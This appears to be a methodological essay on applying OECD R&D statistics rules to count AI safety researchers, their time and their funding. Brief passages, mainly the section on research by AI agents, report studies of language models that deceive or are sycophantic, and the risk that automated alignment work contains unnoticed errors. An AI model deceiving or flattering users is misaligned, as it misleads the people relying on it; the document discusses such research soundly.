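The case for leaving occasional helpers out of the count is that nobody can measure their work well. Two per cent of a year is about four days, and few people could say at the end of the year whether they had spent four days on safety or ten. If the 200 engineers reported 5% instead of 2%, the total would rise by six FTEs, more than half the size of the safety team.

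But the four FTEs are real work, and a fixed threshold can produce very different totals for similar companies. If 200 engineers each spent 9% of their time on safety, a strict threshold would remove 18 FTEs. At 10%, all 20 FTEs would count. A company that spread safety work thinly across its engineers would seem to do much less than one that gave the same hours to a dedicated team. Since the OECD recommends a check rather than an automatic cut, the compiler could report 20.5 FTEs and show the other four on a separate line, labeled as a rough estimate.

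### Researchers, technicians and supporting staff

The OECD divides R&D staff into three groups:

- Researchers conceive or create new knowledge. They develop theories, models, techniques and software, and they usually lead the projects. Managers who plan the scientific side of the work belong here too.
- Technicians carry out scientific and technical tasks, such as writing programs, running experiments and maintaining equipment, normally under a researcher's supervision.
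- Other supporting staff include the secretaries, administrators and craftsmen who work directly on research projects.

The task a person performs on the project determines how they are counted, since job title, degree and seniority can all be misleading. An employee titled researcher who only runs experiments that a colleague designed counts as a technician, and a technician without a degree who designs new experiments counts as a researcher. This rule suits AI companies, where the title "member of technical staff" can cover both jobs.

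It is harder to apply to software, because the same person may design an experiment in the morning and write routine code for it in the afternoon. The OECD's 2025 draft on software states that much of the R&D workforce develops software in some form. It recommends that statisticians reconsider how their surveys use software developers as examples of researchers and technicians, and that they adopt companies' own terms.

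Supporting staff count as R&D staff only if their support is direct. For example, the OECD counts an accountant who manages the budget of one large research project and works only for that team, but not a company's general accounting branch, which handles the budgets of many projects.

At an AI company, the rule affects the engineers who run the computers. If two engineers look after a computing cluster that only the safety team uses, they count as safety staff. If the team uses the same cluster as everyone else, the central department that runs it provides indirect support, and none of its staff count. A company could therefore report fewer safety staff after merging the safety team's cluster with another, even if the team's work didn't change.

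### Counting each person once

People with more than one affiliation can be counted twice. The OECD notes that a headcount compiled from several organisations is best understood as a sum of jobs. FTEs are less prone to this error, provided each organisation reports only the time spent on its own research. A researcher who moves from one company to another at the end of June adds half an FTE to each, for a correct total of one, but adds two to the headcount if both companies report everyone who worked for them during the year. The OECD therefore prefers a headcount on a single date.

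Two organisations may count the same person, even on a single date. To prevent this, the OECD distinguishes a host organisation's external personnel from research that it buys. External personnel are not the host's employees, but they are fully integrated into its research projects and the host manages their work. If an outside organisation manages the work and delivers the result, the host has bought research, and the people count as the outside organisation's personnel.

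The table applies the OECD's rules to people who often have more than one affiliation in AI safety.

| Person | Possible claimants | Who should count the person |
|---|---|---|
| Professor who joins an AI company's project as a consultant | University and company | Both, for the hours spent on their own research, up to one FTE in total |
| Engineer leased from a staffing agency | Agency and host | The host |
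| Doctoral student with a grant from a foundation | University and foundation | The university, if the student works on its research |
| Fellow whom a training programme places with a research group | Programme and group | Whichever manages the research |
| Skilled volunteer at a non-profit | The non-profit and the volunteer's employer | The non-profit, if the contribution is planned, appreciable and essential to the project |

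If the professor's university reports 0.7 FTE and the company reports 0.4, the total of 1.1 exceeds the one-FTE limit, and the statistician should reduce it to one. This is possible only if both organisations name the professor, because the excess can't be seen in a survey that collects only totals.

A strict reading of the OECD's rules for doctoral students could leave out some who work on AI safety full-time. The OECD counts students as internal staff if the university pays them for research, and as external staff if they do research for the university with outside funding or, sometimes, with none. It does not count students who do only independent research, which could include a student who is the only person in their department interested in AI safety.

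Fellowships also show why the date of a headcount matters. Suppose a programme has 80 fellows who each do twelve weeks of full-time research in the summer. Twelve weeks is about a quarter of a working year, so the fellows add about 20 FTEs. A headcount in July would include all 80, while one on 31 December would include none. If both the programme and the host research groups report the fellows, they will be counted twice, as 40 FTEs instead of 20.

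The OECD counts volunteers as research staff only if their research skills are comparable to those of employees. A retired professor who still does unpaid research at a university qualifies, but people who take part in clinical trials as subjects or lend their computers to a project do not. By the same reasoning, someone who spends an evening rating a chatbot's answers for a safety experiment is not research staff.

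### The visiting evaluators at Anthropic

Some staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, are unusually hard to assign to an employer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them now work in Anthropic's offices, using Anthropic's equipment and with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Someone counting people by where they work would probably take them for Anthropic staff.

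Under the OECD's definition, the six would be Anthropic's external personnel only if Anthropic managed their work and had integrated them into its own research. The published terms suggest otherwise. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need and says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This doesn't prove that METR decides what the six do each day, but a team that took daily instructions from Anthropic could hardly be independent. METR should therefore count all six, and Anthropic should count none.

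Anthropic has some power over what METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But having the right to remove confidential information from a report does not mean that Anthropic manages the people who write it.

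An earlier METR project had almost the opposite terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without employee-like access, and Anthropic could veto publication. The three reviewers still count as METR staff. If METR instead lent an engineer to one of Anthropic's safety teams, under that team's manager, Anthropic would count the engineer as external personnel and METR would have to leave the engineer out of its count.

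### How universities estimate research time

University staff usually divide their time between research, teaching and administration, and government grants often pay for all three together. The OECD says that universities mostly don't know what share of this money goes to research. Many countries therefore estimate it from time-use surveys, which ask staff how they divide their working hours.

The OECD recommends asking individual researchers, not the university's administration, how they spend their time. Researchers first report their contractual hours in the reference week, then the percentage of time they spent on research, on teaching and on other work. Administrative work belongs to the activity it supports, so applying for a research grant counts as research and marking exams counts as teaching. If surveying the whole year isn't practical, statisticians can ask about one typical week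 during term and another outside it.

The resulting share is called an R&D coefficient, and multiplying it by the number of staff gives FTEs. Suppose a computer science department has 40 full-time academics, who spend 20% of their time on research during 30 teaching weeks and 65% during 15 other working weeks:

coefficient = (30 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.65) / 45 = 0.35

The department has 40 × 0.35 = 14 FTEs of research. A survey covering only term time would have given 8, and one covering only the other weeks would have given 26.

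Measuring how much of the research is about safety takes a separate question, because a coefficient for computer science covers all research in the field. If five of the 40 academics spend half their research time on safety, the department's safety research comes to 5 × 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.9 FTE. This assumes that the five spend as much of their time on research as their colleagues do. If they are mostly young researchers with little teaching, the true figure could be twice as high.

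The OECD suggests repeating time-use surveys at least every five years, and adjusting the coefficients in between if the gap is longer than two years. That may be acceptable for a whole university system, but AI safety is such a young field that a share measured five years ago would be a poor guide to the present.

Time-use surveys also depend on memory. People asked to divide up a whole year are likely to round to the nearest 5% or 10%, and to remember a big project better than many short interruptions. They may also unintentionally overstate work that they value or that they think makes their employer look responsible, as an academic might with research or an engineer with safety work. Some work fits more than one category. A supervisor who discusses a student's experiment, for example, is both teaching and doing research.

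Asking about the previous week relies less on memory, and spreading the survey over the year keeps the answers representative. Suppose each of the invented company's 200 occasional helpers does all their safety work in a single week, and the company has 50 working weeks. In an average week, four helpers work on safety full-time and 196 do none. The average share of time spent on safety is therefore 2%, which gives the correct total of four FTEs.

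Weekly answers don't work for the 0.1 FTE check, though. The four engineers working on safety that week would look like full-time safety staff, although each spends only 2% of the year on it. To apply the check, a compiler has to ask about the whole year or use project records.

### Research by AI agents

All of these rules assume that people do the research, but AI agents did much of the work in an Anthropic study published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures of small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

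Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores before trying again. Across all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

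Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience of technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

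R&D personnel statistics exclude the agents because the OECD's categories cover only people. The staff who built the system and chose the tests count as researchers. The 28 participants spent at most 224 hours in total, or about 0.12 FTE, and each falls far below the 0.1 FTE threshold for this work.

A statistician might also want to convert the agents' work into FTEs. The ten main runs used at most 2,400 agent-hours and produced about 1,500 scored methods. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, excluding the computing for training, while the human researchers received $150. The table converts the work in three ways, using an 1,800-hour year.

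| Assumption | Equivalent human hours | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent-hour equals a human hour | 2,400 | 1.3 |
| A dollar spent on agents equals a dollar of human pay | 64 | 0.04 |
| A scored method equals a human idea that took eight hours | 12,000 | 6.7 |

The highest figure is nearly 190 times the lowest, and none of the assumptions is convincing. Agents don't work at human speed, their price depends on the market for computing, and many of their methods were similar. Chen and colleagues found, for instance, that 98% used the same basic approach on sycophancy.

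Leaving the agents out is hard to reconcile with the OECD's own rule that function depends on tasks. They would be researchers if judged by tasks alone, because they developed techniques, ran experiments, interpreted the results and wrote papers, all of which are on the OECD's list of typical researcher tasks.

FTEs have never measured how productive people are. A chemist who gets a robot that runs ten times as many experiments is still one FTE. The present rule therefore works well for anyone who wants to know how many people to train or how many jobs the field offers. It works less well for a ministry that uses FTEs to judge how much research is going on, because AI agents can also choose which experiments to run. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from, the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction.

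The comparison is limited because the study covered only failures that existing tests can measure, and people still had to choose or build those tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks that are hard to supervise. On such tasks, automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. This is a reason not to measure agents' effort by the number of results they produce, but it is no reason to ignore that effort, since a count of effort also includes failed human research.

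Agents can also make FTEs a poor measure of effort in the invented company. Suppose four of the ten people on its safety team move to product work, and agents take over their experiments and run ten times as many. The total falls from 24.5 FTEs to 20.5, although the company is doing far more safety research. If the team had stayed the same size and used agents to run extra experiments, the FTEs would not have changed.

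The check on small contributions could make this worse. If 20 engineers each spent 5% of their time directing agents that ran safety experiments overnight, together they would add one FTE, which a strict threshold would remove. The company would then report no staff for what might be its largest safety project. When compilers judge whether a person's small contribution is significant, they should consider the work of any agents that person directs.

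It seems best to leave AI agents out of the FTE total and report their work separately, in agent-hours or computing used. The cost of that computing would go into the spending figures. Anthropic already measures how much computing goes to safety work and how much goes to AI-driven research. A survey could ask AI companies for the overlap, the computing that agents use for safety research.

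## Counting research money once

The money that pays for salaries, offices and computing often passes through several organisations before anyone does research with it. If each organisation reports the full amount it handled, the total will be far too high.

### One grant in four budgets

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million for AI safety research to a regranter, an organisation that passes donors' money on to projects it selects. The regranter keeps $0.5 million for administration and grants $9.5 million to a non-profit. The non-profit spends $7.5 million on its own research and contracts a university to do another $2 million of research.

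| $ million | Budget | Passed on | Spent itself | Research performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Regranter | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Non-profit | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| University | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31.5 | 21.5 | 10 | 9.5 |

The four budgets add up to $31.5 million, more than three times the $9.5 million spent on research. Subtracting the money that each organisation passed on leaves $10 million, which is the research spending plus $0.5 million for running the regranter.

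The OECD avoids this problem by adding up only performers' intramural (in-house) spending. A country's total is its gross domestic expenditure on R&D, or GERD:

GERD = intramural R&D spending by businesses, government, higher education and private non-profits

In the example, the performer total is $9.5 million, made up of the non-profit's $7.5 million and the university's $2 million. The foundation and the regranter add nothing to it. If the regranter had sent the $9.5 million through another regranter that charged no fee, the budgets would have added up to $41 million, but the performer total would have stayed the same.

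The OECD prefers performers' reports because performers are in the best position to know how they used the money, in which year they did the research, and who paid them. A foundation that gave a university $10 million may not know how much of it the university spent on computers, or that the university started six months late.

Performers sometimes know only who paid them directly. The university may think of the non-profit as its funder and never hear of the foundation. The OECD asks performers to name the original source where they can, and suggests that surveys include explicit questions about money that organisations receive and pass on. The non-profit should leave the $2 million it passed to the university out of all its own research figures, because the money came from another organisation and paid for research done elsewhere.

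If the non-profit had paid the university from its own savings, it would report the $2 million as extramural spending. A single organisation can add its intramural and extramural spending to show how much research it supports. Adding the two for every organisation in a country counts purchased research twice, because the buyer reports it as extramural spending and the organisation that does the research reports it as intramural spending.

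### Grants and contracts

The OECD calls payments that buy research "exchange funds" and payments that support research "transfer funds", but it recommends that surveys use familiar examples such as "contracts" and "grants".

An AI company that pays a university to develop a method for detecting deception, and receives the results, is buying research. A foundation that funds the same work is making a transfer, even if it requires yearly reports and open publication, because it gets no significant rights to the results. A government agency that commissions research and then gives away its rights has still bought research.

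The university counts its costs as intramural spending in both cases. But the price of a contract may include profit and a charge for wear on equipment. If an evaluation company spends $1 million on research and charges the customer $1.2 million for it, the performer total includes $1 million, while the customer will probably report $1.2 million.

Under some contracts, the customer buys only a service it needs for its own research. In the OECD's example, a drug company pays a contract research organisation to run a phase 3 trial, and that organisation pays hospitals to recruit and test patients. The contract research organisation counts the whole cost of the trial, including the payments to the hospitals, as its own research, and the hospitals count none of it.

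By the same reasoning, a non-profit that designs an experiment on whether people can tell when a chatbot is lying, and pays a university only to recruit participants, should count that payment in its own research costs. The university should count the cost of any separate research project it runs. If both organisations treat the same research as their own, the total includes the money twice, and if neither does, the total omits it.

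### When a funder total is still useful

A spending total compiled from research performers' reports is a poor guide to funders' plans. The OECD accepts that funders' own reports can help show their intentions. A training programme may infer from a large grant made this year that several organisations will soon be hiring. Funders' reports also show how much a field depends on one foundation, even when the money reaches researchers through regranters.

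Surveys of research performers miss organisations that pay for research but do none. The OECD suggests estimating how many such funders there are and how much they give, then surveying them if the missing amount is large. An AI safety survey would need to include them, because some of the field's biggest funders are foundations.

Funder and performer totals usually differ, even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose the foundation in the example commits its $10 million in December 2026 for work split equally between 2027 and 2028. Suppose also that the university is in another country and the non-profit spends $0.5 million of its 2027 money on a public campaign. The table shows the steps from the foundation's 2026 figure to the research performed in the foundation's own country in 2027.

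| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Foundation's commitment in 2026 | 10.00 |
| Regranter's administration | −0.50 |
| Work planned for 2028 | −4.75 |
| University's work abroad in 2027 | −1.00 |
| Non-profit's campaign in 2027 | −0.50 |
| Research performed in the country in 2027 | 3.25 |

The funder total for 2026 is $10 million and the performer total is zero, and both are correct. GERD includes research done in a country that foreigners pay for and excludes research done abroad that residents pay for, so the university's work belongs in the other country's total.

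Misclassification can widen the gap. Governments sometimes report more spending on military research than their contractors do, because a contract for building aircraft may include research that the contractor doesn't record separately. Something similar could happen if a ministry paid a company to build and run a misuse filter and called the whole contract safety research.

If a donor makes an unrestricted gift to an organisation that does both research and advocacy, with no expectation that any of it will go to research, the OECD treats whatever the organisation spends on research as its own funds. This spending is still included in the performer total, but the donor's share of it does not appear.

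The OECD recommends publishing the difference between the two totals and any known reasons for it. It notes that a difference does not necessarily mean anyone measured badly.

### How G-FINDER removes onward grants

G-FINDER, a survey of funding for research on neglected diseases such as malaria, shows that such a count can work for a single subject. It has collected data every year since 2008, according to Policy Cures Research's *About the survey*, and the World Health Organization's research observatory uses it as its only source of detailed funding data on these diseases. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports total funding of $4.17 billion in 2023.

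Much of the survey's design would suit AI safety. An expert committee sets the scope in writing, including what the survey excludes or only partly covers. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023) gives three criteria for including a disease: it mainly affects people in low- and middle-income countries, it needs new products, and the market is too small to attract enough private research.

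An AI safety survey could borrow the last criterion by leaving out research that companies would do anyway to sell better products. That would suit a funder looking for neglected work, but it would be hard to apply because someone would have to judge what each company would have done without any concern for safety.

Most of the money in G-FINDER goes straight from funders to the organisations that develop drugs, vaccines and other products. A significant part goes through intermediaries. Policy Cures Research's *Funding flows* describes two ways of adding it up, both of which include the money that goes straight to developers:

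- The direct view adds the money that funders give to intermediaries and leaves out the intermediaries' own grants.
- The indirect view adds the intermediaries' grants to developers and leaves out the money that funders gave the intermediaries.

For the invented chain, the direct view gives $10 million and the indirect view gives $9.5 million. Adding both payments would give $19.5 million. The direct view better shows who supports intermediaries, while the indirect view better shows who ends up with the money.

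The indirect view depends on intermediaries reporting their grants, and some G-FINDER intermediaries report few or none. If the regranter reported only $6 million of its $9.5 million in grants, the indirect total would fall to $6 million while the direct total stayed at $10 million. A large gap between the two totals can therefore be a sign of missing reports, although administration costs and delays between receiving and spending money also contribute to it.

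Neither view is quite a performer total. Even with complete reporting, the indirect view would assign all $9.5 million to the non-profit, whereas the OECD would assign $2 million of it to the university. G-FINDER's coverage also depends on its staff knowing whom to ask. Policy Cures Research explains that when the survey adds a disease, staff look for organisations known to be active in that area. They have also made special efforts to reach public funders and developers in poorer countries. The staff of an AI safety survey that began with well-known American and British funders would need to make the same effort.

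### Rented, owned, donated and shared computing

Computing is one of the hardest costs to count. Two research teams can use the same number of chips for the same number of hours but report very different spending, depending on how they got the chips.

| How the team gets computing | OECD treatment |
|---|---|
| Rents it | A current cost |
| Buys its own computers | A capital cost, in full in the year of purchase |
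| Receives computers as a gift | Left out of the total, though a country can record their market value separately |
| Shares computers with other teams | Only the research share counts |

Suppose one non-profit rents computing for $2 million a year, while another spends $6 million on computers that last three years. The first reports $2 million each year. The second reports $6 million in the first year and nothing in the next two, although both do the same amount of research throughout.

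The second non-profit's accounts would probably spread the cost through depreciation, which charges part of the price to each year of use. At $2 million a year, this would make the two non-profits look alike. But adding three years of depreciation to the purchase price would count $12 million for computers that cost $6 million.

The OECD therefore leaves depreciation out of the research total. It suggests that surveys collect depreciation on a separate line, because companies often include it in their internal research accounts and may otherwise include it in the total by mistake. A reader who wanted to know how much computing power AI safety researchers used in a given year could replace purchases with the depreciation on that line. The national accounts similarly count the wear on equipment and the return its owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

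It is less clear whether to count donated computing. The OECD excludes gifts of equipment from the total because no money changes hands, but when an institution uses a building free of charge, it allows statisticians to estimate the value of that use and include it. Free cloud computing credits seem closer to the free building, because researchers use the machines without owning them.

There are two reasons to put such credits on a separate line. Credits advertised at $1 million may cost the donor much less to provide. And if the donor has already counted the same machines in its own research spending, including the credits would count the machines twice.

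When research and other work share equipment, the OECD recommends dividing the cost, for example by the number of research staff who use it or by the time they use it. Suppose safety researchers are 10% of the people who use a company's $300 million computing cluster, but their work takes up only 4% of the computing time. Dividing by people assigns $30 million to safety research, while dividing by computing time assigns $12 million. Computing time is the better measure here because the number of people is a poor guide to how much computing they use.

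The cost of training a commercial model is also difficult to count because safety researchers often study models that their company trained to sell. Under the OECD's 2025 draft on software, companies should exclude software costs that do not contribute directly to the research, as well as the cost of software that they expect to earn money on its own. The safety total therefore excludes the cost of the original training but includes the cost of any extra runs in which researchers retrain the model to see whether it becomes deceptive.

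### Pay in shares and payments within a company

The OECD counts stock options as part of the cost of research staff, along with salaries, bonuses and pension contributions. This could have a large effect on measured research spending at AI companies whose value changes quickly. Suppose a company gives a safety researcher a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $600,000. If the share price doubles by the next year and the company gives the same salary and number of shares, the researcher's cost rises 60%, from $1 million to $1.6 million, for the same amount of work.

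The cost is real, because the company could have sold those shares to investors. But separate figures for cash and shares would be more useful for comparing companies with non-profits, which have no shares to give. The compiler should also value the shares on a fixed date, such as the day of the award.

Payments between companies in the same group can be counted twice. If an American parent pays its London laboratory $50 million for safety research, the laboratory should report $50 million of intramural research, and the parent should report the payment as extramural. However, the parent's published accounts may include the payment in its own research spending. The OECD notes that large companies often combine research they do themselves with research they pay others to do for their benefit. Adding the parent's published figure to the laboratory's survey answer would then count the $50 million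 twice.

Some subsidiaries also make large payments towards their parent's research and get no research in return. The OECD excludes these payments from the subsidiary's own research and counts the work where the parent does it. It also wants companies to report what the research actually cost, because the prices that companies in a group charge each other may not reflect that cost.

### Amazon's answer to its regulator

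Company accounts can't always replace a survey of research spending, as Amazon's show. The company put its research in a broad category called "technology and content". BloombergQuint's *Amazon Doesn't Believe in Research and Development Spending* points out that this category mixed significant new work with routine changes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked for a separate research figure, and in January 2018 it asked whether Amazon could identify or estimate one at all (SEC 2018).

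In its reply, Amazon (2018) called any dividing line imprecise and said that it did not manage its staff, projects or budgets in a way that separated research from other work. The company said it had spent less on designing and testing its voice assistant, Alexa, than on refining it afterwards, so a narrow research figure would understate its investment. It added that any method of dividing the costs would require judgements so subjective that the result would mislead investors.

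Most of this argument is about whether investors would find the figure useful. Amazon supported the argument by noting that investors had asked only one question about research spending in three years of calls. A statistician has a different purpose and can accept a rough estimate with a stated margin of error. The lack of separate records is a more serious obstacle, because without them a company might be unable to make even a rough estimate.

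As a result, Amazon is missing from the European Commission's ranking of the 2,000 companies that spend the most on research, according to *How much does Amazon invest in R&D?* (Buntz, 2025). Yet Amazon (2025) told a US senator that it was one of the largest spenders on R&D, at "tens of billions of dollars each year". This figure shows that the omission matters, but it is far too vague to include in a total.

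An AI safety count should disclose which figures are missing. If two companies report $40 million and $60 million and a third gives no figure, the compiler should publish a total of $100 million for two companies and note that the third company's figure is missing. Entering zero for the third would make a company that keeps poor records look like one that does no safety research.

### The newest figures for AI safety

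The largest published figures related to AI safety funding measure different things, and none of those in the table measures only spending on AI safety research.

| Figure | What it is | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 | Grant commitments | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving: over $1 billion in 2026 | Forecast of grant commitments | The same |
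| UK AI Security Institute: £66 million in 2025/26 | Budget allocation | The whole institute |
| UK AI Security Institute: £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned budget | The whole institute |
| Anthropic: $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 | Spending | Computing and infrastructure for all purposes |
| Anthropic: roughly $800 billion | Commitments to buy computing | All purposes |

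Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

These commitments will pay for work over several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The two grants total about $138 million. If both organisations spend the money evenly, that comes to about $58 million a year while the grants overlap.

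Not all of the money will pay for safety research, either. Fieldbuilding includes bringing new people into the field, and much of Epoch AI's work is about how capable AI systems are and how they affect the economy. Anyone compiling the statistics would have to ask each grantee how much it spent on safety research in a given year.

Public grant lists can also miss money. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 list of funders, relies on published grants for its Coefficient Giving figures, and its author doesn't know the total of the unpublished ones. The list also includes an organisation that started as a training provider in 2022 and began making grants in 2026. If a larger funder on the list pays for those grants, adding the two funders' figures would count the same money twice.

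The figures for the UK AI Security Institute come from the government's research plans. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) plans to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million, or about 9% before adjusting for inflation. It expects the planned budget to maintain the institute's current operations, but warns that its figures are a guide and that actual spending may differ.

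The institute spends some of its money on research done elsewhere. It runs a £5 million programme that gives grants of up to £200,000 per project, as described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A university that wins one of these grants should count the research, and the institute should leave the grant out of its intramural total. The institute should also leave out routine testing, even though the government pays for it from a research budget.

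EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the $8.945 billion as spending. It covers infrastructure and computing for customers as well as computing for AI research and development. Anthropic says that 6% of its research computing went to safety work in one week of July. Multiplying the full expense by 6%, which gives about $537 million, would be wrong because the 6% applies only to research computing. If half the expense were for research computing, the safety share would be about $268 million, but that estimate would still assume that one week in July was typical of the preceding six months.

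Anthropic's commitments are an even worse measure of current effort. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, that sum would last about 45 years.

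## Measuring growth without mistaking revisions for change

In July 2025, ONS estimated that the UK had 690,900 FTEs in green jobs in 2023. In March 2026, it estimated 652,100 for 2024 and reported a fall of 10,800, or 1.6%, from 2023, so it had lowered its 2023 estimate to about 662,900. Subtracting the 2024 estimate from the original 2023 estimate would give a fall of 38,800, or 5.6%, but about 28,000 of that comes from the revision.

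To avoid mistaking a revision for change, a statistician has to compare totals that use the same definition and method and are based on data from the years they describe. Of the yearly totals behind the best-known growth rates for AI safety, only the one for 2025 is based on data from its own year.

### Two official revisions

Nearly all of the British revision came from waste collection and treatment. In July 2025 ONS put waste jobs in 2023 at 158,400 FTEs. The March 2026 figures imply 129,300, or 29,100 fewer. Small upward revisions elsewhere offset part of the drop. The change also halved the measured growth in waste jobs between 2015 and 2023, from 57,300 to about 28,200. ONS gives only general reasons for its revisions, such as businesses correcting their earlier answers.

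Revisions can also go up. ONS first estimated the number of green jobs in 2020 at about 526,000. Six months later, *Experimental estimates of green jobs, UK* (2024) put the 2020 figure at 533,200.

BLS also revised its American figures for 2010. *Green Goods and Services (GGS) employment by industry sector* compares the first estimate, 3,129,112 jobs, with the revised one, 3,243,533. *Green Goods and Services Summary* (2013) measured growth to 2011 from the revised figure and found 157,746 more jobs. Starting from the first estimate would give an increase of 272,167, and the results would be even less accurate for some parts of government.

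| Green jobs | 2010, first estimate | 2010, revised | 2011 | Growth from first estimate | Growth from revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,129,112 | 3,243,533 | 3,401,279 | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| Federal government | 156,707 | 208,744 | 213,340 | 36.1% | 2.2% |
| Local government | 476,479 | 436,002 | 424,201 | −11.0% | −2.7% |

One reason for the revision was a new set of industry codes. The first survey covered 333 industries, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BLS Counts Green Goods and Services Jobs*, and the second covered 325. BLS's *Green Goods and Services Technical Note* explains that the second survey still added some factories the first had left out, because the new codes merged some excluded manufacturing industries with included ones. BLS also changed how it filled in missing answers. It then recalculated 2010 under the new rules, so the 4.9% compares two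 years measured the same way.

Recalculation can't undo every change of method. In the second survey, BLS dropped one of its mailings and phoned employers sooner, so the share of answers that came by phone rose from about 35% to 58%. If employers describe their business as greener on the phone than on paper, some of the measured growth comes from the shift to phone answers. BLS doesn't report such an effect, but the same doubt would apply to an AI safety survey that switched from questionnaires to interviews.

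### Sampling error in a trend

Even when the method stays the same, estimates from two samples can differ by chance. ONS estimated that British offshore wind employed 16,400 FTEs in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 9,100 to 23,800. An equally uncertain estimate for 2024 from an independent sample would have to differ by more than 10,000 FTEs, or over 60%, for the change to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

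Larger totals are steadier, but their yearly changes can still mislead. ONS's *Low carbon and renewable energy economy, UK* (2026) puts employment in low-carbon businesses at 284,600 FTEs in 2022, 317,000 in 2023 and 304,000 in 2024. The confidence intervals for all three years overlap, so the rise and fall may be sampling error. ONS suggests looking at changes over three to five years instead. The 51.6% increase since 2015 is much too large to be sampling error.

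BLS tested each change for statistical significance. A change in the American total had to be at least 59,825 jobs to be significant at the 90% confidence level, and the actual increase was well above that. In professional and technical services, an increase of 26,595 jobs was not significant, while an increase of only 3,054 in leisure and hospitality was. To judge whether a change is real, readers need to know how precise the estimates are as well as how large the change is.

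A list of AI safety organisations has no sampling error in this sense, because it isn't a random sample, but a compiler who guesses every organisation's size afresh each year adds similar noise. If the guess for one research centre rises from 20 people to 25, nobody can tell from the list whether the centre hired five people or the compiler changed their mind.

### Projecting today's staff into the past

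*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that the number of technical AI safety organisations grew 24% a year and their FTEs grew 21% a year, based on exponential curves fitted to data for 2010 to 2025. It reports growth of about 30% a year for both non-technical organisations and their FTEs.

McAleese estimated each organisation's size only for 2025 and assumed that it had been the same since the organisation was founded. The series therefore includes Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company started. One reader who had been around in 2015 thought the figure for that year, about 50 FTEs, was too high and guessed at most 30. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to the assumption of constant sizes.

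The assumption usually makes growth look too slow. Take a field of two organisations, one that started in 2015 and now has 50 staff, and one that started in 2023 and now has 10. The annual growth rate is:

growth = (final total / initial total)^(1 / number of years) − 1

If each organisation's size stayed constant, the field had 50 people in 2020 and 60 in 2025. If the older organisation instead grew linearly from one person in 2015 to 50 in 2025, it had 1 + 49 × 5/10 = 25.5 people in 2020.

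| Assumption about the older organisation | Field in 2020 | Field in 2025 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always had 50 staff | 50 | 60 | about 4% |
| Grew in a straight line from one person | 25.5 | 60 | about 19% |

McAleese used the straight-line assumption in 2022 but points out that some organisations grow quickly and then stay the same size. If the older organisation in the example had reached 50 people by 2018 and stopped hiring, 4% would be right.

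The choice matters just as much for the real list. The table applies both assumptions to the published sizes and founding dates of the technical organisations. The last column gives the totals McAleese estimated at the time.

| Year | Constant sizes | Straight line from one person | Estimated at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 108 | about 34 | |
| 2020 | 154 | about 80 | |
| 2022 | 386 | about 158 | 277 |
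| 2025 | 604 | 604 | 604 |

From 2020 to 2025, technical FTEs grew about 31% a year assuming constant sizes and about 50% a year assuming straight-line growth. Both rates are higher than the published 21%, which also covers the slow decade before 2020. A forecast for 2030 would be about 1,600 technical FTEs at 21% growth and 4,600 at 50%. In 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* suggested that the field could reach 1,000 by the end of the decade.

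The 2022 estimate of 277 falls between the two reconstructions for that year, which suggests that neither assumption describes the field well. Calculating growth from the two dated estimates would be better, but they differ in scope. The 2022 total included the 80 or so people outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 list has no entry for such people. Growth from 2022 to 2025 is about 30% a year if the 2022 total includes those 80 people and about 45% if it excludes them.

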